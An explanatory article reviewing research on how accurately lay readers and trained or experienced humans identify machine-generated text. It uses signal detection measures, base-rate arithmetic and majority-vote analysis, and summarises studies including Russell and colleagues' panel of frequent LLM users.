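# How well trained human experts detect machine-generated text

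## The detection task and how performance on it is scored

Human detection of machine-generated text means judging, without detection software, whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Teachers make this judgement about essays and editors about submissions, and researchers have run experiments to measure how often such judgements are right. The results differ widely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy on AI-generated self-presentations was 50–52%, about the same as chance. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five readers (the label that more than half of them chose) was wrong about one article in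 300. Both results can be correct, because the experiments used different readers and different texts. A percentage of right answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test worked.

In most experiments, readers judge one text at a time. Russell and colleagues gave each reader batches of 60 non-fiction articles in random order. Thirty came from American newspapers and magazines, and an LLM wrote the other thirty from the same titles and subtitles, which the readers did not see. For each article, the reader labeled it human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the telling passages and wrote a paragraph of explanation. The confidence ratings make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely readers' confidence matches their accuracy. Some studies combine the label and the confidence into one scale. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human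 Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, some of them by Claude, on a five-point scale from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI", without knowing how many were AI-generated. The reader classified 108 correctly, mistook six human texts for AI and mistook six AI texts for human.

It is less obvious what should count as "AI". *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's prose from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. A person or a model can supply either, which makes four cases. Text is usually called AI-generated if an LLM wrote the prose, whoever supplied the ideas. That definition is harder to apply when an LLM has only lightly edited a text. One dataset that Desai and colleagues use includes human texts in which an LLM changed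 a median of 2% of the words, and they count the result as AI prose. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. Whether a reader is right to call a lightly edited text human therefore depends on the definition.

### Why LLM text has habits a reader might learn

An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, notes that the model cannot delete a token once it is added, so any tendencies it has acquired remain visible in the text, whereas a human writer would delete some of them in a second draft.

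A model's leanings towards certain words come mostly from its training. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama model and compared the continuations. One version had learned only from a large body of text. The other had also been trained on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The first version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the second used it 51.4 times. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

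Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. Raters chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward propose that training on very many such judgements turns this slight preference into a strong one. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, so the study is evidence that human feedback contributes, but it doesn't show that feedback is the main cause.

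Using LLMs changes the grammar of people's writing as well as its vocabulary. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with LLMs had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote themselves, and about a third more adjectives.

A stylistic habit helps a reader identify machine-generated text only if human writers lack it, and that depends on the genre. Boggia counted the "not X, but Y" construction in texts by three Claude models and by human authors. The models used it about twice as often as people did in speeches and about a fifth as often in informal question-and-answer writing, though neither result would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. In argumentative essays the rates were close, at 22.0 per 10,000 words for the models and 17.2 for the humans, so a reader who treats the construction as a giveaway there will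 sometimes mistake a person's writing for a machine's.

Models also do not all write the same way. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) presents evidence that each model has its own consistent style, and that models from 2024 favour formal, noun-heavy prose while those from 2026 are more direct and argumentative. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that a small core of statistical signals, such as lexical diversity, carries over between models, but a larger set does not. Learning to recognise one model's writing may therefore not help a reader recognise another's.

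### Three kinds of expert

Studies use the word "expert" for three quite different groups of people.

Frequent LLM users are people who regularly write or edit with these systems. They include the five experts studied by Russell and colleagues, who had no training in detection and received no feedback on their answers. Four of them came from a group of ten recruits who all used LLMs often and had a professional background in editing or writing, and only these four passed an entry test. The fifth had performed strongly in a pilot. The experts were therefore selected for their results as well as their background. What people use LLMs for may also matter, since one of the study's non-experts used them daily, though not for writing.

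Subject experts are people who know the field a text is about, teach, or study language, and they may never have paid attention to LLM output. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes studies in which running coaches judged training plans and clinicians judged mental-health advice. In another study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. There is no strong reason to expect that someone who knows what a good half-marathon plan contains will also know how a chatbot phrases one.

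Researchers have trained the remaining group in detection, usually with examples, feedback on their answers, or lists of cues (features that readers take as signs of a text's origin). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work on GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

The claim that experts cannot spot AI text may be true of lecturers but false of copyeditors who use ChatGPT all day.

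### Hits, false alarms and what accuracy leaves out

Two rates measure how well a reader classifies single texts. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI-generated texts that the reader labels AI. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of human-written texts that the reader labels AI. Papers on detection often call these the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. When half the texts are AI-generated, accuracy follows from the two rates by a formula that the University of Birmingham gives in a teaching handout:

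accuracy = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

When half the texts are human-written, accuracy depends only on the difference between the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F), so readers with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for machine output. A suspicious reader with 90% hits and 50% false alarms has an accuracy of 70%, the same as an even-handed reader with 70% hits and 30% false alarms.

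Accuracy mixes a reader's ability to tell the texts apart with their leaning towards one answer. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out. In this model, each text gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of being AI-written. AI texts give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some people write like chatbots and some chatbot prose is plain. The reader says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds a private cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both hits and false alarms. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the two kinds of text overlap less in the reader's perception.

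Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of text, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the texts apart. The suspicious reader's d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and the even-handed reader's is 0.52 − (−0.52), or 1.05 when calculated from unrounded values. The lecturers in the review, with 57% hits and 36% false alarms, have a d′ of about 0.53.

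Bias is a reader's tendency to favor one answer over the other. Stanislaw and Todorov measure it with c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which is zero when the reader favors neither answer and negative when the reader tends to say "AI". The even-handed reader has a c of 0, and the suspicious reader has a c of −0.64.

By d′, the suspicious reader is the better detector of the two. With a criterion strict enough to bring false alarms down to 30%, that reader should catch about 78% of the AI texts, compared with the other's 70%. But d′ doesn't show which reader to trust with a student's essay, where the false alarm rate matters more. A study should therefore report the hit rate and the false alarm rate along with d′.

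d′ is independent of bias only if readers' impressions are normally distributed with equal spread for both kinds of text. It also can't be calculated directly for a reader who catches every AI text or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of AI and human texts. When half the texts are AI, a perfect score then gives a d′ of about 4.3 on a test of 60 texts and about 5.4 on a test of 300, so at the top of the range d′ mostly reflects the length of the test.

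### Base rates

The base rate is the share of AI-generated texts among those a reader judges. It is usually 50% in experiments, but not in classrooms or journals.

The share of a reader's flags that are correct depends on how common AI-generated texts are, even when the reader's skill stays the same. A reader who flags 90% of AI-generated texts and 10% of human ones would be close to the real reader who judged 108 of 120 introductions correctly, and would get exactly that score if half the introductions were AI-generated. Among 1,000 texts, half of them AI-generated, this reader flags 450 AI texts and 50 human ones, so 90% of the flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are AI-generated, the reader flags 45 AI texts and 95 human ones. Only about 32% of the flags are then correct, and about two in three accused writers are innocent.

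The same arithmetic gives the share of correct flags for other readers and other base rates.

| Reader | 50% AI | 20% AI | 5% AI | 1% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% hits, 50% false alarms | 64% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 70% hits, 30% false alarms | 70% | 37% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 90% | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| 90% hits, 0.5% false alarms | 99% | 98% | 90% | 65% |

The last row uses the strictest cap on false alarms that Jabarian and Imas (2025) consider for software detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it, and only then measure how much AI text the detector still catches. The same order makes sense for human readers, although an institution can't set a person's threshold directly.

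Real base rates are uncertain and vary by field. Boggia cites an estimate that authors used an LLM on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Boggia also cites an estimate that LLMs substantially modified about 6% to 17% of the text in peer reviews at major AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. Neither figure counts fully AI-generated texts, so both are at best a rough guide to the base rate.

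A reader who knows the base rate should adjust their criterion to it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the best criterion from the base rate and how bad each of the two errors is. If 5% of texts are AI-generated and the errors are equally bad, a reader should say "AI" only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from an AI text as from a human one. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the factor becomes 190. For the reader with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, moving to the 19-fold criterion would cut hits to about 55% and false alarms to under 1%, and about four in five of the texts they flagged would be AI-generated. Landy reports that people tend to shift their criteria in the right direction but not far enough, and that they choose poorly when the base rate is far from 50%.

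The two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. Desai and colleagues consider falsely accusing a human writer far worse than missing an AI text. They mention a case from May 2026 in which critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The organisers gave the author the award after an inquiry cleared the author of misconduct.

### When the reader sees two texts

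Some experiments use forced choice, in which readers see a human text and an AI text side by side and pick the one a person wrote. Readers only have to choose the more human-seeming text, so they need no threshold for calling a text AI. This removes any bias towards answering "AI" or "human", but it also makes the task easier, so forced-choice scores are not comparable with single-text accuracy.

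The size of the advantage follows from the same model. The reader compares two noisy impressions whose averages lie d′ apart. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, not 1, so the proportion of correct choices is the share of a normal curve below d′/√2. Turning this round gives the conversion:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A forced-choice score of 70% thus corresponds to a d′ of 0.74, and an unbiased reader with that sensitivity would classify only 64% of single texts correctly. Conversely, an unbiased reader who scores 70% on single texts should score about 77% on pairs. The conversion is approximate because, as Landy points out, people in forced-choice tests often favour one position over the other. The single-text score is the one that applies in practice, since a teacher with a suspicious essay has no matching human-written text to compare it with.

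### When a reader makes no errors

A perfect score on a short test doesn't show that a reader's error rate is close to zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors on n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, which says that after no errors on n texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

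The panel in Russell and colleagues' study did not flag any of 150 human-written articles as AI-generated, an excellent result that is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 2%. If 5% of texts were AI-generated, a panel that caught all of them and had a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 19 human texts for every 50 AI texts it caught. Lowering the upper bound to 0.5% would require 600 human texts without a mistake, or at least 50 hours of work per reader at this panel's pace of 8 to 12 articles an hour.

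The bound also holds only for texts like the ones in the test. Software can process enough documents to show this. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that Desai and colleagues prompted to act as a detector, flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents from existing benchmarks, or 0.01%. It flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram labelled human. Some of those articles may be AI-generated, since nobody could confirm who wrote them.

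## Lay readers: chance or a little above it

Lay readers, people with no relevant training who haven't been screened for skill, mostly score between 50% and 60% on tests where guessing earns 50%. The experiments that best explain why are several years old. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested 4,600 people and identified which features of the texts had misled them.

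### Judging online profiles

The texts were self-presentations, the short descriptions people write of themselves on websites. The researchers collected real ones from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. They then fine-tuned a language model on each collection, training it further so that it would produce similar texts. They used two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 for the Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 for the others. The Airbnb profiles were 30–60 words long and the others 60–90.

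Participants knew that some of the profiles were AI-generated. Each participant rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI, which split the answers into two groups of similar size. Using the full scale gave similar results.

Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50–52%. Participants suspected 46.2% of profiles, so an accuracy of 51.7% implies a hit rate of about 48% and a false alarm rate of about 45%, which gives a d′ below 0.1.

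Neither a bonus nor feedback helped. Half of the people judging dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, for getting at least 9 of 12 right, and they scored 51.6%. Half of those judging freelancers learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they scored 51.2%. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reported more success in training people with feedback. The median judgement took 14.3 seconds, but people who took longer were no more accurate, and neither were people with more technical knowledge. Participants over 50 did slightly better than younger ones, at 53% against 51%.

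### Rules of thumb that failed

Participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). People who agree but are not right must share some mistaken ideas, so the researchers looked for those ideas.

Halfway through, each participant explained one judgement. About 40% of the explanations concerned content, such as details about family or life experience, which participants took as signs of a human author. Grammar accounted for 28% and tone for 24%. Participants differed on whether grammatical errors pointed to a poor AI or a fallible human.

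People often misreport their own reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured about 180 features of the profiles. They had another 1,300 people label the texts for nonsense, repetition and grammatical problems, which software could not measure reliably. They then used one statistical model to estimate how each feature changed the odds that a participant would suspect AI, and another to estimate how it changed the odds that an AI had written the profile.

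| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspect AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear effect |
| Family words | −9% | no clear effect |
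| Focus on the past | −6% | no clear effect |
| Greater length | −10% | no clear effect |

Readers were right that nonsense suggests a machine, as in an AI-generated profile of an Airbnb host who had lived in Vermont for ten years and loved skiing there in the summer. They were also right that repetition suggests a machine and chatty words suggest a person. But they wrongly associated grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words with AI, and contractions with people, when each was more typical of the other. Family words and first-person pronouns didn't help readers tell the two apart, since the models had learned from thousands of real profiles and produced sentences like "My husband and I have lived in Denver for 20 years".

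To see how well readers would have done with only the good cues, the researchers tried a simple rule that called a profile AI-generated if at least one in three labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for individual readers, though it had a slight advantage because it pooled the opinions of two or three people. Since even this rule got about four profiles in ten wrong, bad rules of thumb explain only part of the failure. The rest is that such short texts gave readers little to go on.

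The shared mistakes also made readers easy to fool. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which profiles people would take for human, though these were only about 58% accurate. They then generated a large number of new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most human, and showed a sample of them to 600 new participants. The participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Among the selected freelancer profiles, they judged 71% to be human.

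The researchers achieved this by only filtering the model's output, without training it to write better. If every answer other than "human" counts as suspicion, the hit rate was 34.3% and the false alarm rate 48.3%, which gives a d′ of about −0.36. A negative d′ means that readers perceive a difference between the two kinds of text but draw the wrong conclusion from it.

These findings may not apply well to today's chatbots. The models in these experiments imitated real profiles and were not trained on human feedback, which Juzek and Ward link to the overuse of words such as "nuanced". People who associated long words with AI were wrong about GPT-3 profiles but could well be right about models from 2024, which favour formal, noun-heavy prose. Readers still use some of the same cues, however. In *A moral Turing test*, participants did better than chance at telling moral judgements written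 by people from those written by LLMs, and still relied on first-person wording to decide.

Outside the laboratory, readers sometimes call writing "AI-generated" to mean that it is generic or shallow, not that a machine wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* collected Amazon reviews, many of which use the phrase in this sense. Readers who use it this way will suspect dull human writing and mistake lively machine-generated text for human work.

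### Newer models and other kinds of text

Lay readers do somewhat better in a larger mix of genres. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them AI-generated, in ten genres, and kept 7,943 of 9,164 answers after quality checks. Accuracy was around 59%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46 for an unbiased reader, and these readers leaned only slightly towards "human". With almost 8,000 answers, the result is clearly better than chance, but the readers still misjudged about two in every five texts.

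Structured and factual formats were easier to judge than more complex genres, and accuracy also depended on which LLM had written the text. A single figure for "human accuracy" therefore depends partly on the test's mix of texts. Participants could tick descriptors to justify an answer, and they associated monotony and poor cohesion with AI, much as the readers of Airbnb profiles had associated repetition with it. Ticking descriptors had very little effect on accuracy, as did practice, with a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%.

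Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) are more pessimistic about news, concluding in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot reliably tell human from machine text. On their website, 1,054 people read news fragments from human sources and from six LLMs, including GPT-4o and three smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They rated each fragment on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and rated separately whether the news seemed genuine. Across 2,318 judgements, the ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly, and all six models had average ratings near the middle of the scale.

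Loth and colleagues' design is too unbalanced to support such a firm conclusion, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-generated. If the judgements were divided in the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. The imbalance also means that a person who always answers "machine" would be right about 98% of the time, so a high score can reflect suspicion rather than skill. People who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but they may simply be warier.

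The study's figures are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged at least 5 fragments, with a median of 12. But 1,054 people judging at least 5 each would have made more than 5,000 judgements, over twice the number reported. The study should carry little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran three experiments on short stories. In the first, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. They also rated stories higher when told, truly or falsely, that a person wrote them.

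The other two experiments tested detection by forced choice. Each of 905 adults read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and picked the one they thought was human. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, they were right roughly 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Forced choice is the easier kind of test, so these scores are worse than they look. They convert to a d′ of about −0.36 and 0.07.

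The lower score matches that of the readers who judged the filtered online profiles. If the 905 people divided about evenly between the two experiments, chance alone would almost never produce a score as low as 40%. Most likely, readers noticed which story was better and credited it to the human. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. A poetry experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* fits this explanation, since its readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

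The gap between 40% and 52% is a reason to be cautious about results from small sets of texts. The first experiment used only six stories. If the detection experiments used equally few, one clumsy human story or one unusually good ChatGPT story could move the average by several points. The more robust finding may be that readers who reported more experience with AI were better at picking the human story, while those who knew more about fiction were not.

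### What an average over readers hides

Ramos's systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, is the broadest summary of this research. Ramos searched Scopus for work from 2025 and 2026, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, and kept 30 studies of text, images and voices. Seventeen reported doubts that people could do better than chance, and six reported the opposite. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates from the text studies were statistically above 50%.

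In one study, 576 Hungarian adults judged narrative texts in their own language and were right 66% of the time. In another, very small experiment, 21 women talked with a partner who might be a chatbot. Those the researchers had warned about this were right 85% of the time, and the others 52%. In most detection experiments, researchers tell participants that some of the texts are AI-generated. People reading reviews or posts online get no such warning, so laboratory scores may overstate how often they notice AI-generated text.

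The review groups results by type of content, not by readers' experience with LLMs. It divides the text studies into media texts (such as posts and conversations) and technical texts (such as reports and manuscripts). It therefore counts lay readers, surgeons and university lecturers together. Russell and colleagues' study of frequent LLM users is not among the thirty studies it covers.

Ramos acknowledges a related limit. Most of the studies reported one pooled figure for all their readers, so the review has to assume that readers within a study are much alike. But very different groups can have the same average. Suppose that 1,000 people each judge 12 texts, and that 950 of them guess while the other 50 are right 99% of the time. Their average accuracy is about 52%, the same as for the readers of Airbnb profiles. It would also be 52% if all 1,000 people were equally and very slightly better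 than chance. Only individual scores would distinguish the two groups, because about 45 people in the mixed group should get all 12 texts right, and in the uniform group probably nobody would. By the same reasoning, an average of 59% could come from a group in which 18% of the readers are almost always right and the rest are guessing.

Pooling also understates skill when readers differ in how readily they call a text machine-generated. A suspicious reader with 90% hits and 70% false alarms and a trusting one with 30% hits and 10% false alarms each have a d′ of 0.76, but their pooled rates of 60% and 40% give a d′ of only 0.51. Such differences between readers are probably common. Loth and colleagues found one cluster of participants who distrusted nearly everything and another who trusted nearly everything.

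The review's statistics can also make good readers look no better than chance. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of readers, not the number of judgements. This is sensible when many people each judge a few texts, because one person's answers are not independent of each other, but it works badly when a few people judge many texts. In one of the thirty studies, two raters of personal statements for a physical therapy programme identified the AI-generated ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to nearly 100%, so Ramos could not count this result as better than chance.

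Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, one by a person and two by ChatGPT. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the stories apart correctly. A person tossing a coin for each story would label all three correctly 12.5% of the time, so a test this short cannot show which of those translators had any skill.

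To find skilled readers, researchers need to give each person many texts and report individual scores. Jakesch and colleagues could not have recruited frequent ChatGPT users, because they ran their experiments before its release in November 2022. Russell and colleagues tested individuals on long series of articles, and the four participants who, unlike the experts, did not regularly write with LLMs did little better than chance.

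## Five frequent LLM users who were almost always right

Russell and colleagues set out to find the upper limit of human skill at detection. They knew from earlier work that average readers fail and that individuals vary widely, so they looked for the best readers they could find, gave each of them 300 articles, and asked for a written explanation of every answer.

### Matched articles

The human-written articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, National Geographic and the New York Times. To generate a matching AI article for each one, the researchers gave the LLM its title, subtitle, publication, section and approximate length, and asked for quotations from relevant experts. In one prompt, they requested about 750 words for the Science section of the New York Times under the headline "The Science That Makes Baseball Mud 'Magical'". In the first experiment,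 the human articles averaged about 650 words and the AI articles about 625, so length was not a useful clue for readers.

The LLM had no reporter's notes, so it had to invent its interviews. In Desai and colleagues' terms, it supplied the ideas as well as the prose. When a journalist gives an LLM real interviews to write up, readers have fewer invented quotations to notice. Russell and colleagues did not test that kind of text.

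The researchers hid the headlines because identical headlines would have linked the two articles in a pair. But each batch of 60 still had two articles on every topic, so a reader who noticed could have compared the two on baseball mud and picked the more human one. That forced-choice task is easier than judging each article alone. Russell and colleagues say that readers were unaware of the pairing. One reader's answers in the fifth experiment support this, because that reader called 59 of the 60 articles human, which would be odd for someone who knew that half were not. The other readers' answers don't show whether they noticed the pairing.

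The researchers hired native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid them $2 an article, or $2.82 on average with bonuses. Readers spent roughly five to eight minutes on each article, while the people who judged online profiles for Jakesch and colleagues typically took 14 seconds. The researchers asked for written explanations partly to discourage skimming, since crowd workers in an earlier experiment had "read" long texts within seconds. Each reader who completed all five experiments cost $865, and the researchers say they could not afford more readers.

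### Sixty articles by GPT-4o

In the first experiment, five people with varying experience of LLMs judged whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four did little better than chance. The fifth, a freelance editor and proofreader who worked on LLM-generated text every day, judged 58 correctly. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more readers with backgrounds similar to the editor's, who did about as well on the same articles. The researchers call the editor and these four recruits experts, and the original four non-experts.

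| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.5% | about 0.1 |
| Five experts | 92.7% | 3.3% | 94.7% | about 3.3 |

Russell and colleagues also report slightly different false alarm rates, 52.5% for the non-experts and 4.0% for the experts. The experts' individual scores give a false alarm rate of 3.3%, or five in 150 judgements of human articles.

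The four non-experts were about as accurate as the people who had judged online profiles, even though each article was about ten times as long as a profile and they had spent minutes on it. Working with words for a living did not help either. One of them was a writer, one was an English tutor who also wrote copy, and one did transcription and editing. The fourth worked in finance and used LLMs daily, but not for writing. The non-experts were still almost as confident in their answers as the experts.

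### What the experts noticed

The two groups explained their answers differently. The non-experts treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew the particular words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than LLMs, but the experts knew that the opposite is true. Lay readers had made the same mistake with profiles written by GPT-2 and GPT-3. The non-experts also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook many journalists' writing for AI text, although journalists are expected to write neutrally.

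To see which cues the experts used, the researchers had GPT-4o sort all 1,500 of the experts' explanations into categories. An explanation could fall into several. Beforehand, two of the researchers agreed on labels for a sample of 25, then adjusted their instructions to GPT-4o until it mostly reproduced those labels.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What experts associated with AI | What experts associated with people |
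|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Stock words such as "vibrant" and "crucial" | Concrete, unexpected words, such as "chunky" or "musky" for food |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things | Sentences of very uneven length |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Flawless grammar | Small errors, and a mix of dashes and brackets |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing | Jokes and fresh comparisons |
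| Quotes | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike | Short fragments worked into the reporter's own sentences |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explanation and irrelevant detail | A simple style that flows |

Other cues were less common. Experts mentioned formatting in 15.0% of explanations, conclusions in 13.1% and names and titles in 11.7%.

These percentages show how often experts mentioned a cue, whether or not their answer was right, so a common cue isn't necessarily a reliable one. Experts cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for false alarms, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Their own list of AI words, compiled for the researchers, includes "health", "community", "life" and "such as", and almost any article contains some of these. An expert who only checked for words on the list would have labeled nearly every article machine-generated,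 so the experts must have been judging how many such words were too many and how the writer used them. GPT-4o did not detect machine-generated text as well as the experts did even when given their guide, which also suggests that the list leaves out much of their skill.

Only one of the five experts noticed how often the AI articles used the names Emily and Sarah. GPT-4o, the model in the first experiment, used at least one of them in 63.3% of its articles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the second, did so in 70%.

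The experts generally looked for different things. Only one noticed the names. Two others focused on grammar and lists of three, a fourth on whether an article flowed and had a reason to exist, and a fifth on whether people would really say what they were quoted as saying. *real human detectors verdicts*, a public copy of the annotations, shows these differences in the experts' comments on a National Geographic article about Moo Deng, a pygmy hippo in a Thai zoo. All five correctly called it human. One liked the alliteration in the opening sentence and doubted that an LLM would mention hippos spraying their faeces. Another saw varied sentences and none of the usual AI words. A third suspected AI at first, then found typos. The others pointed to the conversational tone and the lack of padding about the hippos' wider significance.

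Explanations like these are useful as data, but experts don't always know why they reached a verdict. In 2.6% of explanations, they relied on intuition or gave reasons that fitted no category, such as a sentence having a human "ring" to it. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) used the experts' annotations to train a detector that explains its answers. The researchers instructed the model that prepared the training data to name the cause behind each cue and avoid vague reasons, such as a phrase feeling like something a person would choose.

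### Why a panel of five beats one reader

Over the five experiments, the experts' majority vote caught 149 of 150 AI articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones. Individual experts were less accurate, on average catching 86.9% of the AI articles and flagging 5.6% of the human ones.

A majority of five is right when at least three members are right. If each member is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct majority is:

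p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three readers are right. With the experts' hit rate of 92.7% in the first experiment, these are 0.685, 0.270 and 0.042, which add up to 99.7%. One expert would miss about 7 AI articles in 100, and the panel about 1 in 300. The panel reduces false alarms even more. If each expert wrongly flags 3.3% of human articles, three or more will flag the same one only about once in 3,000 articles.

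Voting does much less for weak readers.

| Accuracy of one reader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 92.7% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Readers as weak as the four non-experts, who were right 52.5% of the time, would need a panel of more than a thousand to reach 95% accuracy by majority vote. When readers do worse than chance, voting lowers their accuracy. When Jakesch and colleagues selected the AI profiles that looked most human, individual readers judged only 34.3% of them to be AI-written, and a majority vote of five such readers would have caught about 22%.

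The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this arithmetic in 1785, and it is the first and simplest of those covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong and that voters err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters notoriously violate the independence assumption. Without it, they argue, large crowds still do better than small groups but remain fallible. Independence could also fail in text detection, because an AI article with none of the familiar cues would probably fool most of the panel at once.

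The results of Russell and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the experts tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, each expert's hit and false alarm rates in each experiment imply that the panel would get about 1.3 of the 300 articles wrong. It got one wrong. The experts' errors therefore overlapped little, probably because they looked for different things. One panel error is too little evidence to say much more, and even that error points to some overlap.

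The article, about the search for a ninth planet, came from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that the experts first saw in the fourth experiment. According to Russell and colleagues, the three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure did not find enough in those categories to call it AI. The names didn't help either, because o1-pro tends to quote real people, and here it attributed quotations to real astronomers. The last sentence, which describes the search as "driven by powerful new telescopes and the human desire to uncover the unseen", is more suspicious. The experts' guide lists uplifting endings like this as a sign of AI.

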